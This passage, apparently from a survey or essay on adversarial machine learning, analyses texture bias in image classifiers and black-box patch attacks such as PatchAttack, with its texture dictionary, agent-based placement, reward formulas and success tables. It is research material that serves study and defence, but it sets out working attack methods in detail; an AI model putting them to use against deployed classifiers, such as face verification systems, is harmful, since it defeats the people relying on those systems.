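| Both patterns moved together | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the orange moved | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

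Moving both patterns together leaves the matrix unchanged, because the sum contains the same products in a different order. Moving the orange away from the stripes makes the last entry 0. The matrix therefore records that the image has orange stripes, but not where they are.

Cutting up a real image and rearranging the pieces also creates new edges where the pieces meet. Filters in deeper layers respond to larger regions, so their Gram matrices still reflect the arrangement within each region.

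### Making an image with a given texture

Gatys and colleagues use these matrices to synthesise new images:

1. Pass an example of the texture through VGG-19 and store the Gram matrices of several layers.
2. Start a new image as random noise and calculate its Gram matrices.
3. Measure how far they are from the stored ones.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the new image's pixels so that the mismatch shrinks, and repeat.

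For a layer with N filters and M positions, the mismatch is

E = Σ (Gᵢⱼ − Ĝᵢⱼ)² / (4N²M²),

where Ĝ belongs to the new image. The search minimises a weighted sum of E over the layers. In the example above, N is 2 and M is 4. Moving only the orange changes the stripes × orange entry by 5, and this entry appears twice in the full matrix, so E is 50/256, or about 0.20. If both patterns move together, E is 0 and the two images count as the same texture.

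Gatys and colleagues got little more than noise when they matched only the lowest layer. When they matched every layer up to the fourth pooling layer, many of the results were almost indistinguishable from the original texture, although the method sometimes failed on very regular structures such as brick walls. It turned a photograph of an object into a jumble of recognisable fragments. The method also failed on a network with random weights, so it depends on what the filters have learned.

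This synthesis needs gradients, but an attacker can compute them on a public copy of VGG-19 without querying the target. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses the same procedure, with slightly different weights for the layers.

Gatys and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has only the Gram matrix. They trained a linear classifier on the matrices from VGG-19's last pooling layer. The true class was among its five most probable answers for 87.7% of ImageNet images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The classifier needed almost no information about where things were in the image. But filters this deep respond to large regions, so the test does not show that small patterns are enough to classify an image.

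### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on images whose shape and texture conflict. They made these images with style transfer, a relative of texture synthesis that keeps the contours of one image and gives it the texture of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

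The full test had 1,280 such images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures in 16 everyday categories. All four networks in the test had classified every source image correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose a category. The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

| Observer, 2018 | Shape | Texture |
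|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

To find out whether the networks' design was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a training set in which texture is useless for identifying the object. They repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps most of the object's shape but replaces its surface. They trained ResNet-50 and three BagNets on each dataset. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small squares of the image and cannot relate distant parts. The table gives the share of test images for which the true class was among the top five answers.

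| Network | Largest region it can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Squares nine pixels wide are enough to classify most ImageNet images correctly by this measure, though they are nearly useless on Stylized-ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet therefore has little need to learn whole shapes.

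Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the bias comes largely from the training images, not the architecture. The retrained network was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion, but *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) found it no more resistant to textured patches.

### The dispute over texture bias

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without a network recognising more shapes. *FlexiViT* (2022) reports that networks that divide the image into larger tiles have a higher shape bias, mainly because they recognise fewer textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, that a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

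The score also doesn't show how often networks give neither answer. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of the ImageNet labels instead of the 16 categories, convolutional networks picked the shape's class for 4% of the images, the texture's class for 21%, and some other label for the remaining 75%. People struggled with the textures too, and agreed with each other much less about them than about the shapes.

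*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three further criticisms of the 2018 test. The borrowed textures bring colours and pieces of outline with them. They fill the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the image than shape does. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

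Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. To suppress texture, they smoothed the image with a filter that preserves strong edges. To suppress shape, they cut the image into tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

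| Observer, 2025 | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Shuffling small tiles of the images reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than removing texture did. Shuffling also had the larger effect in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture.

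A weakness of the comparison is that the two treatments are not equally strong. By the paper's own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling the small tiles left about 18% of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also adds false edges along the borders of the tiles.

Much of the disagreement also depends on how researchers distinguish texture from local shape. The small tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the 33-pixel squares that BagNet-33 could use lie wholly inside one tile. Shuffling destroys nearly all the others, although they are too small to show the layout of most objects. Burgert and colleagues would count this as a loss of local shape, whereas Gatys and colleagues would count many of the destroyed patterns as texture, since their synthesised images preserve local arrangements.

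Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten by texture. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. But they designed the set so that shape and texture would be about equally easy to recognise, which makes a result near one half more likely. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues, but not which it would rely on more in an ordinary photograph.

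This dispute matters little for patch attacks, because both sides agree that ordinary convolutional networks depend heavily on patterns that fit in a small region. A patch can carry such patterns whether they count as texture or as local shape.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into tiles and can relate distant tiles to each other from its first layer. Two papers from 2021, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* and *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, found a higher shape bias in transformers than in convolutional networks. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a transformer with 22 billion parameters.

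The size of the region a network can use may matter more than the transformer design. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) gave a convolutional network filters up to 31 pixels wide and measured a higher shape bias in it than in Swin, a transformer that relates tiles only within local windows. Training matters too. In Burgert's tests, the standard transformer and the ResNet-50 with modern training had similar results, and CLIP's results were closest to people's.

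*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that several recent transformers can use shape to separate objects from their backgrounds even when the textures are random. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image encoders still mostly followed texture on images where shape and texture conflicted. Training them with guidance from language shifted them toward shape.

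A high shape bias is also a poor guide to how a network will respond to an attack. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images so that the original texture disappeared but a convolutional network still gave the right label. On these images, a transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than a second convolutional network did, although some edges survived, which should have favoured the transformer.

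### Evolved images with no object in them

If local patterns carry much of the evidence for a class, a classifier should be able to label an image confidently even when it contains no object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary search. Fitness is the network's confidence in a class, and the search keeps the fittest image found so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In each round, it mutates one of these images, queries the network, and replaces the current best image for any class where the new one scores higher.

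The way the search encoded the images greatly affected the classifier's confidence. When the search evolved a separate value for every pixel and colour, the median confidence across the classes was 21.6% after 20,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Passing a coordinate through a sine function repeats a pattern across the image, so this encoding easily produces regular designs. The median confidence rose to 88.1% after only 5,000 generations.

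People could not recognise most of the images, but many made sense to them once they knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The search had found features that distinguish a class, and these were enough for the classifier without the rest of the object.

Many images repeated one element many times. To test whether the repetition mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images, the network's confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had added some evidence, but the remaining ones were enough for most of the confidence. A network that relied on the layout of the whole object should have been less confident when an image contained dozens of buttons and no remote control.

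Some of the patterns also worked on other networks. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architecture again from a different random start, the two copies agreed on the label for 64% of the evolved images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on 17% to 21%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Retraining the ImageNet network with evolved images as an extra class cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help on handwritten digits.

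### Procedural noise

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, replaced evolution with formulas that graphics artists use to draw surfaces. Each pattern has four parameters, and the attacker adds it to a photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

Perlin noise starts from a grid with a random direction at each point and blends smoothly between the points. The program adds finer copies of the result to get a value S at each pixel, and then turns it into bands:

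pattern = sin(2π · φ · S).

If S rises from 0 to 0.5 across part of the image and φ is 8, the sine goes through four full cycles and produces four pairs of light and dark bands. The other parameters are the horizontal and vertical scale and the number of finer copies. Gabor noise instead scatters many small striped blobs over the image. Its parameters are the width of the blobs, the spacing and angle of the stripes, and the number of directions the stripes run in.

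Co and colleagues tested 1,000 patterns of each kind on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted every wrong label as a success, even on photographs the network had already mislabelled. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving the smallest share of correctly labelled photographs that one Perlin pattern must have changed to a wrong label.

| Network, 2018 | Errors without the pattern | Errors with it | Newly fooled, at least |
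|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 70% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 66% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 48% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 32% |

This was the strongest pattern on Inception-v3, but typical patterns also did well, with median error rates of 57.7% for Perlin noise and 49.1% for Gabor noise. Random noise of the same strength never raised the error rate above 27.9%, so the structure of the pattern matters much more than the size of the change.

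An attacker who can try several patterns on each photograph does better still. When the attacker could choose from 1,000 Perlin patterns, the error rate reached 93.6% on Inception-v3 and 98.3% on VGG-19. Co and colleagues also used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next parameters to try. There were only four parameters to set, and successful attacks took fewer than ten queries on average.

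Most of the patterns did not push photographs toward any particular class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the classifier gave no single wrong label to more than 10% of the photographs. Some exceptions fit the texture explanation, such as a Gabor pattern that produced the label "window screen" for 37.8% of the photographs it fooled. Co and colleagues think the noise mainly disturbs simple features that many classes share, and that texture bias alone does not explain why such faint patterns work.

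### What this predicts for patches

A simple model shows how a patch could use these effects. Suppose a classifier gives each position in the image its own class scores and averages them. A dog covers 20% of a photograph, and each position on it scores 4 for "dog". All other scores are 0, so the average for "dog" is 0.8.

A plain grey patch over half of the dog cuts this average to 0.4, but every other class stays at 0 and the label doesn't change. Covering the whole dog removes all the evidence for "dog", but the attacker can't control which class replaces it. A plain patch should therefore work mainly in untargeted attacks, and it may have to be large.

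Suppose the patch has a leopard texture that scores 4 for "leopard" at each position. If the patch hides half of the dog, it covers 10% of the image and both classes score 0.4, so a slightly larger patch or a stronger texture changes the label to "leopard". On the background, the same texture would have to cover more than 20% of the image, because the dog would keep its full score. A textured patch should therefore work in targeted attacks too, and it should need the least area where it also hides the object.

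Real networks combine evidence in more complicated ways, and most of the experiments above covered the whole image with texture or noise. The closest evidence for small regions comes from Nguyen's evolved images, for which the classifier's confidence stayed mostly intact after some of the repeated elements were removed. The procedural noise results suggest that an arbitrary pattern will seldom produce a chosen class, so a targeted attack needs textures made for that class. Yang and colleagues stored such textures in a texture dictionary.

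## Textured patches chosen from a dictionary

Yang and colleagues built their texture dictionary for PatchAttack, a score-based attack that pastes small squares of texture onto a photograph. It uses reinforcement learning rather than a genetic algorithm, so a small neural network, the agent, learns by trial and error which texture to use and where to put it. The 2020 paper also tests the same textures with a simpler search, as well as plain patches, so readers can tell how much each part of the attack contributes.

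### Plain patches

In 2016, Fawzi and Frossard fooled classifiers by covering parts of a photograph with black rectangles. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, count this among the first black-box attacks. The attack chooses the rectangles by Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which works on one arrangement at a time and proposes random changes to it, such as moving or stretching a rectangle. The sampler always accepts a change that improves the arrangement. It sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, with a probability that falls the worse the change is. Accepting worse changes helps the sampler escape from arrangements that no single change would improve.

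Yang and colleagues used a version with three grey rectangles as their baseline, then replaced the sampler with an agent. Two opposite corners define a rectangle, so each rectangle takes four numbers and three take 12. A coloured version adds red, green and blue values for each rectangle, for a total of 21 numbers.

Plain patches carry little evidence for any target class, and the dictionary is meant to supply it.

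### Building the dictionary

Yang and colleagues built the dictionary from the ImageNet training set, which has about 1,300 photographs in each class, and a copy of VGG19 trained on the same photographs. For each class, they took four steps:

1. **Mask the background.** A method called Grad-CAM uses VGG19's gradients to make a heat map of the regions that most support the class. They scaled the map to run from 0 to 1 and kept only the regions above 0.8. Otherwise, the textures for "lionfish" might consist largely of water.
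2. **Measure the texture.** They passed each masked photograph through VGG19 and took the Gram matrix of one layer in each of the first four blocks. These layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, so the four matrices together form a list of 348,160 numbers.
3. **Group similar textures.** The k-means algorithm divided the lists into 30 clusters, placing each list in the cluster with the nearest average. They kept the 30 averages, each of which represents about 43 photographs.
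4. **Synthesise the images.** They turned each average into an image with the synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues, taking 10,000 gradient steps per image.

With 1,000 classes, this produced 30,000 texture images. Averaging removes the peculiarities of single photographs, and using 30 clusters per class preserves some variety within each class. Mahmood and Rathbun point out that the best number of clusters depends on the dataset.

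Building the whole dictionary took 300 million gradient steps, but an attacker targeting one class needs only 30 textures, which take 300,000 steps to make, and can reuse them on any photograph.

The stored images contain more than fine surface patterns. The deepest of the four layers responds to regions 84 pixels wide, while a square patch covering 4% of a 224 by 224 image is only about 45 pixels wide, so a patch can carry a recognisable piece of an object, such as part of a fin. Burgert and colleagues would call some of this local shape.

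### How the agents choose and place patches

All the textured patches in an attack are squares of the same fixed size. For each one, the agent makes five choices:

- the row and column where the patch goes on the photograph
- which of the target class's 30 textures to use
- the row and column at which to cut the patch out of that texture

With a patch 45 pixels wide and textures the same size as the photograph, there are about 31 billion combinations, but the search has only five values to set. If it chose the patch's colours freely, it would have to set 6,075.

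The agent is a recurrent network that makes the choices one at a time. At each step, it gives every option a probability that depends on the choices already made, and the program draws one option at random. After the last choice, the program pastes the patch onto the photograph, queries the classifier and calculates a reward:

targeted: r = ln pₜ

untargeted: r = ln(1 − pᵧ)

Here pₜ is the probability of the target class and pᵧ is the probability of the true class. For plain patches, whose size can vary, the reward also includes a penalty proportional to the patch area.

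While the target class's probability p is small, the targeted reward nearly equals GenAttack's fitness, log(p / (1 − p)). Both attacks get the same signal from the classifier but use it differently.

Mahmood and Rathbun give the untargeted reward as the logarithm of the difference when another class's probability has the true class's subtracted from it. This can't be right, because the difference is negative until the other class overtakes the true one, so the logarithm would be undefined for most of the attack.

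To train the agent, the program lowers the loss −r · ln P, where r is the reward and P is the probability the agent gave to its choices. The rewards are all negative, so the program first subtracts a baseline from r. Suppose the agent gives three textures chances of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. It tries the second, and the target's probability is 0.04, so the reward is −3.2. If the baseline is −3.9, the reward is 0.7 above it. An update with a step size of 1 then raises the second texture's chance to 0.48 and lowers the others to 0.35 and 0.17. Without the baseline, the same update would have made the second texture less likely.

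Among evolutionary searches, this method is most like natural evolution strategies. But the agent's distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian, and the agent can learn that a texture works only in certain places. The method has no population of candidates to breed from and doesn't use crossover or mutation.

Each agent places one patch. If the patch does not fool the classifier, a new agent trains on the photograph with that patch in place. This repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a maximum number of patches. Each agent therefore has only five choices to learn, whereas a joint search for four patches would involve 20. However, later agents cannot move earlier patches, even if a different combination would have worked better.

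### What texture gains

The 2020 tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For untargeted attacks, Yang and colleagues allowed at most 10,000 queries per photograph and reported the share that the network still labelled correctly. Before the attack, ResNet-50 labelled 72.8% correctly.

| Patches, untargeted attack on ResNet-50 | Search | Accuracy left | Patch area | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
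| Three grey rectangles | Metropolis-Hastings | 0.4% | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| Three grey rectangles | Agent | 0.0% | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| Three coloured rectangles | Agent | 0.0% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Up to four textured squares of 4% | Agents | 0.3% | 5.06% | 1,137 |
| Up to eight textured squares of 2% | Agents | 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 |

All five attacks succeeded almost every time, so they differ in how much of the image they cover and how many queries they use. Even well-placed grey patches needed to cover only 6.57% of the image. In the simple averaging model from the previous section, a plain patch would have to cover nearly the whole object. Real networks must either depend on a few small regions much more than that model assumes, or give other classes enough support that one overtakes the original class once a small part of the object is covered.

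The average area can't fall below the size of one patch, so texture seems to reduce it only slightly when each patch covers 4% of the photograph. The average of 5.06% is about 1.3 patches per photograph. With 2% patches, the average area falls to 3.10%, or about 1.6 patches.

The tenfold drop in queries probably overstates the benefit of texture, because the attacks stop at different points. The textured attack stops adding patches once it succeeds, but the sampler always draws 10,000 arrangements and keeps the best. The agent for plain patches earns a higher reward by shrinking them, so it may keep searching after the label has changed. The averages don't show how soon the plain patches first fooled the network.

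Targeted attacks, with a limit of 50,000 queries, separate the methods far more clearly.

| Patches, targeted attack on ResNet-50 | Search | Success rate | Patch area | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three grey rectangles | Metropolis-Hastings | 23.2% | 71.54% | 50,000 |
| Three coloured rectangles | Agent | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Up to ten textured squares of 2% | Agents | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
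| Up to ten textured squares of 4% | Agents | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| Up to ten textured squares of 10% | Agents | 100% | 15.36% | 3,747 |

Grey rectangles hid more than two thirds of the image but produced the chosen class less than a quarter of the time, as the averaging model predicted. Textured squares of 4% succeeded almost every time while covering about a tenth of the image. Results were nearly the same on DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNetV2, with success rates of 99.7% to 99.9%, coverage of 9.6% to 10.4% of the image, and 8,223 to 8,953 queries.

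The last three rows show a trade-off between patch area and queries. Going from squares of 2% to squares of 10% doubles the total patch area but cuts the queries by three quarters, which would save about $18 per photograph at Google Cloud's 2025 price. With larger squares, the attack needs fewer squares and fewer queries for each one. Ignoring overlaps, it used an average of 3.9 small squares, 2.5 medium ones or 1.5 large ones, and the queries per square fell from about 4,000 to 2,400.

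The 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because ten squares, each 10% of the photograph's area, could cover all of it. In untargeted attacks on all four networks, squares of 2% both covered less area and needed fewer queries than squares of 4%.

The attack relies on being able to add multiple patches. When Croce and colleagues limited it to one patch on ResNet-50, it succeeded in 49.0% of untargeted attacks with a patch of 20 by 20 pixels and 6.0% of targeted attacks with a patch of 40 by 40.

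### Separating the textures from the search

In their supplement, Yang and colleagues ran Metropolis-Hastings sampling with the same coloured rectangles and texture dictionary that the agents used. Each cell below gives the classifier's remaining accuracy (untargeted attacks) or the attack's success rate (targeted attacks), followed by the patch area and the mean number of queries. Each textured square covers 4% of the image.

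| Attack on ResNet-50 | Metropolis-Hastings | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, coloured | 0.2%; 16.88%; 10,000 | 0.0%; 5.41%; 9,681 |
| Untargeted, textured | 1.1%; 5.42%; 3,522 | 0.3%; 5.06%; 1,137 |
| Targeted, coloured | 24.8%; 69.63%; 50,000 | 25.9%; 18.45%; 28,361 |
| Targeted, textured | 99.8%; 10.89%; 14,345 | 99.7%; 9.97%; 8,643 |

Targeted attacks succeed so often because of the textures, which raised the success rate from about 25% to nearly 100% with either search. Switching between the searches changed the result by one photograph in 1,000.

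The agents mainly help the textured attack by reducing the number of queries. Sampling needed 3.1 times as many queries for untargeted attacks and 1.7 times as many for targeted ones. With plain rectangles, reinforcement learning reduced the area much more, from 16.88% to 5.41% in untargeted attacks. Those searches had to find the size and shape of each rectangle as well as its position. The textured squares have a fixed size, so a weaker search has fewer ways to waste area.

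Plain colour matters little. With either search, changing from grey to the best colour found reduced the patch area in untargeted attacks by only about 1.2 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the small differences in area between the two textured searches may be due to chance. The differences in the number of queries are probably too large to be due to chance, although better settings for the sampler might have narrowed them.

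### Evolving patches from ready-made material

If plain sampling works with the dictionary, a genetic algorithm should work too. A candidate could be a list of patches, each described by five numbers. Crossover could exchange whole patches between two parents, which would keep each texture with the place where it works. Mutation could shift a patch by a few pixels or switch its texture. Unlike the sequence of agents, this search could revise all the patches at any time.

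Differential evolution would fit less well than a genetic algorithm because it creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. The difference between two positions gives a useful direction, but textures are numbered arbitrarily, so the difference between texture 12 and texture 5 means nothing. The search would need a separate rule for choosing textures.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *QRPatch*, present a texture-based black-box attack with a genetic algorithm, which appears to be the closest published relative of this idea. Other attacks evolve some of the same choices:

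- *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) takes a sticker with fixed contents and uses differential evolution to find its position and rotation on an object. This is like a dictionary with one entry.
- DevoPatch, the label-only attack by Chen and colleagues, cuts its patch from a photograph of the target class and evolves only the two corners of the rectangle.
- *Evolutionary Black-box Patch Attacks on Face Verification*, from 2025, uses genetic algorithms to evolve patches that both mislead a face verification system and blend into the face.
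- *IMPACT*, also from 2025, uses differential evolution to search for the mask and contents together.

A more recent attack, PATCH-BANDIT, jointly searches for a patch's position, texture and size under a strict query limit. It attacks object detectors, which find and label several objects in an image. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that it suppressed the detector's original top class on 77.5% of images, with a median of 49 queries and a patch area of 8.3%. These figures are not comparable with PatchAttack's targeted results, because suppressing a class is closer to an untargeted attack. They do suggest that a useful search over texture and position no longer needs thousands of queries.

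### A network trained to rely on shape

If textured patches work because networks rely more on texture than on shape, a network trained to rely on shape should resist them. Yang and colleagues considered such a network the best potential defence against their attack. They tested one that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where an object's texture is unrelated to its class, alongside defences such as feature denoising.

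Each cell gives the accuracy left or the success rate, then the patch area and the mean number of queries.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Shape-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, squares of 4% | 0.3%; 5.06%; 1,137 | 0.5%; 5.19%; 1,242 |
| Untargeted, squares of 2% | 0.3%; 3.10%; 983 | 0.2%; 3.17%; 1,031 |
| Targeted, squares of 2% | 97.6%; 7.80%; 15,728 | 96.3%; 8.36%; 17,443 |
| Targeted, squares of 4% | 99.7%; 9.97%; 8,643 | 100%; 10.31%; 9,229 |
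| Targeted, squares of 10% | 100%; 15.36%; 3,747 | 100%; 15.52%; 3,822 |

The original table lists the second row as squares of 10%, but a single square of that size would cover more than three times the reported area.

Yang and colleagues found essentially no difference between the networks. The attack needed slightly more area and 2% to 11% more queries on the shape-trained network in every comparison, so the training may have helped a little, but it fell far short of stopping the attack.

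This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the texture explanation. One of several possible explanations is that the network may have depended less on shape than its name suggests. Before the attack, it labelled 73.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, slightly more than the standard ResNet-50. This accuracy suggests that Yang and colleagues attacked one of the networks that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on both stylized and ordinary photographs. If so, the 81% shape bias, which was measured for a network trained only on stylized images, does not apply, and training would still have encouraged the attacked network to learn ordinary textures.

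The dictionary's images also contain local shapes. Stylized-ImageNet keeps many outlines intact, so a network that has learned to recognise a lionfish by its spines might respond to a patch full of spines.

Shape bias is also an average over images that the attacker did not choose. An attacker sends thousands of queries to find the texture, crop and position that work best on one photograph. A network that follows shape in most conflicts between shape and texture could still treat a few local patterns as strong evidence for a class, which is enough for an attack.

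A later experiment suggests another weakness in how networks weigh a small region against the rest of the image. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran untargeted textured attacks on ImageNet's validation images, using up to four patches and covering at most 10% of the image. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, and then trained ResNet-50 with methods normally used to train DeiT-S. RandAug randomly distorts the training images, MixUp blends two whole images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label between the two classes according to area.

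| Network, 2021 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 with RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 with MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix and RandAug | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 47.7% |

The transformer's advantage disappeared once ResNet-50 had similar training. Bai and colleagues had expected CutMix to help because it accustoms the network to covered and mixed images. Its training images look much like the attack, and they teach the network to classify a photograph of a dog with a small piece of leopard pasted on it as mostly a dog. Stylized-ImageNet doesn't teach this, since each image shows one object with one style over the whole scene.

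The network was still vulnerable with CutMix. When Bai and colleagues allowed ten patches, accuracy fell to 34.5% for the best ResNet-50 and 28.9% for DeiT-S. They tested only untargeted attacks, so the results don't show how much CutMix would help against targeted ones. The basic ResNet-50 kept far more of its accuracy than in the 2020 tests, probably because the attack in those tests could cover up to 16% of the image with four squares of 4% each.

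Together, the two experiments support a narrower explanation. A textured patch works only if a small region counts as strong evidence for a class in the network, even when the rest of the photograph shows something else. The network doesn't have to prefer texture to shape in general.

### Does the attacker need the training data?

Chen and colleagues object that the dictionary depends on the ImageNet training set, and that an attacker in practice cannot obtain all the data used to train a black-box model. PatchAttack's tests don't address this objection, because VGG19 and all the target networks were trained on the same dataset.

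Yang and colleagues made the textures with VGG19 and left VGG networks out of the targets to test whether the textures transfer between architectures. The textures did transfer, working on four other designs. To see whether ordinary adversarial patches would do the same, they used Brown's white-box method to make one patch per class on VGG19, each covering 8.95% of the image, and tried these patches on the other networks.

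| Network | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a white-box patch | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (used to make the patches) | not given | 0.2% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.8% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.1% | 57.8% | 1.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 0.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.8% | 56.0% | 0.1% |

The white-box patches worked almost perfectly on VGG19 but were nearly useless for targeted attacks on other networks. Yang and colleagues conclude that these patches overfit to the network used to make them, while the textures capture patterns that many networks associate with a class. Averaging over many photographs and matching the statistics of real images, instead of directly maximising one network's score, probably both help the textures transfer.

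The comparison is biased towards the textures, though, because the textured attack used thousands of queries to adapt its patches to each photograph and target network, while the white-box patches apparently had no such search. Some of the difference may therefore come from the queries rather than the textures. A fairer test would also let the agents choose positions and crops from a dictionary of white-box patches.

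The objection is also overstated. A targeted attack requires textures for only one class, and step 3 of the construction works with any collection of photographs large enough to form clusters. Mahmood and Rathbun note that an attacker can also obtain textures from outside sources. For example, an attacker who wants a service to label an image as a leopard can find pictures of leopards without the service's training data. Textures are harder to obtain for private classes, such as the employees in a company's face recognition system, and for services whose labels don't correspond to any public dataset.

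DevoPatch, by Chen and colleagues, does not use a dictionary. The attacker needs one image that the target model already labels as the chosen class, and this image need not resemble the training data. The attacker therefore doesn't have to synthesize textures or use a second network, but can draw only on the contents of a single photograph instead of choosing from 30 textures.

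## Searching for a patch's position, shape and content together

The textured attack uses squares of one fixed size and takes their contents from a dictionary of stored images, leaving only five choices per patch. Without the dictionary, an attacker must also search for the contents, and may vary the shape and number of patches too. A patch area of 2% on a 224 by 224 image is 1,003 pixels. A single square of that area has about 37,000 possible positions. If the 1,003 pixels can lie anywhere, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose them, and each choice still needs 3,009 colour values.

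*IMPACT* blames the difficulty on having to set shape, location, number and content jointly, and argues that earlier attacks lose strength by treating each one separately. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a patch can lie over a dog's head or beside the dog, and can contain either dark fur or leopard spots. The classifier gives these margins, where a negative margin means a wrong label:

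| Position | Dark fur | Leopard spots |
|---|---|---|
| Over the head | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Beside the dog | 0.40 | −0.05 |

If a search starts with dark fur over the head, changing only the patch's contents or only its position worsens the margin. A search that changes one at a time and accepts only improvements therefore stays at 0.20, although changing both at once would fool the classifier. The shape and number of patches complicate the search further. At a fixed total area, a long thin patch can cross several parts of an object but has little room for texture, and two patches can hide two separate parts but each has half the room of a single patch.

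### Position, with the contents fixed

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured the effect of a patch's position in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, using a benchmark called PatchMap. They pasted ready-made patches from a public collection at every second row and column of a photograph and recorded ResNet-50's prediction each time. The patches were 50 pixels wide, and they also tested copies shrunk to 25 and 10 pixels.

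The journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports testing two patches at three sizes on 2,000 photographs, with 12,544 positions for each combination, which comes to 150 million predictions. The preprint reports 100 to 150 million predictions, but it describes ten patches on 50,000 photographs, which would need about 19 billion. In a trial on 50 photographs, skipping every second row and column did not change the results, because ResNet-50's first layer moves across the image two pixels at a time.

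The table shows how often each patch changed a correct label to any wrong one. The figures for random positions come from a separate test on the same network.

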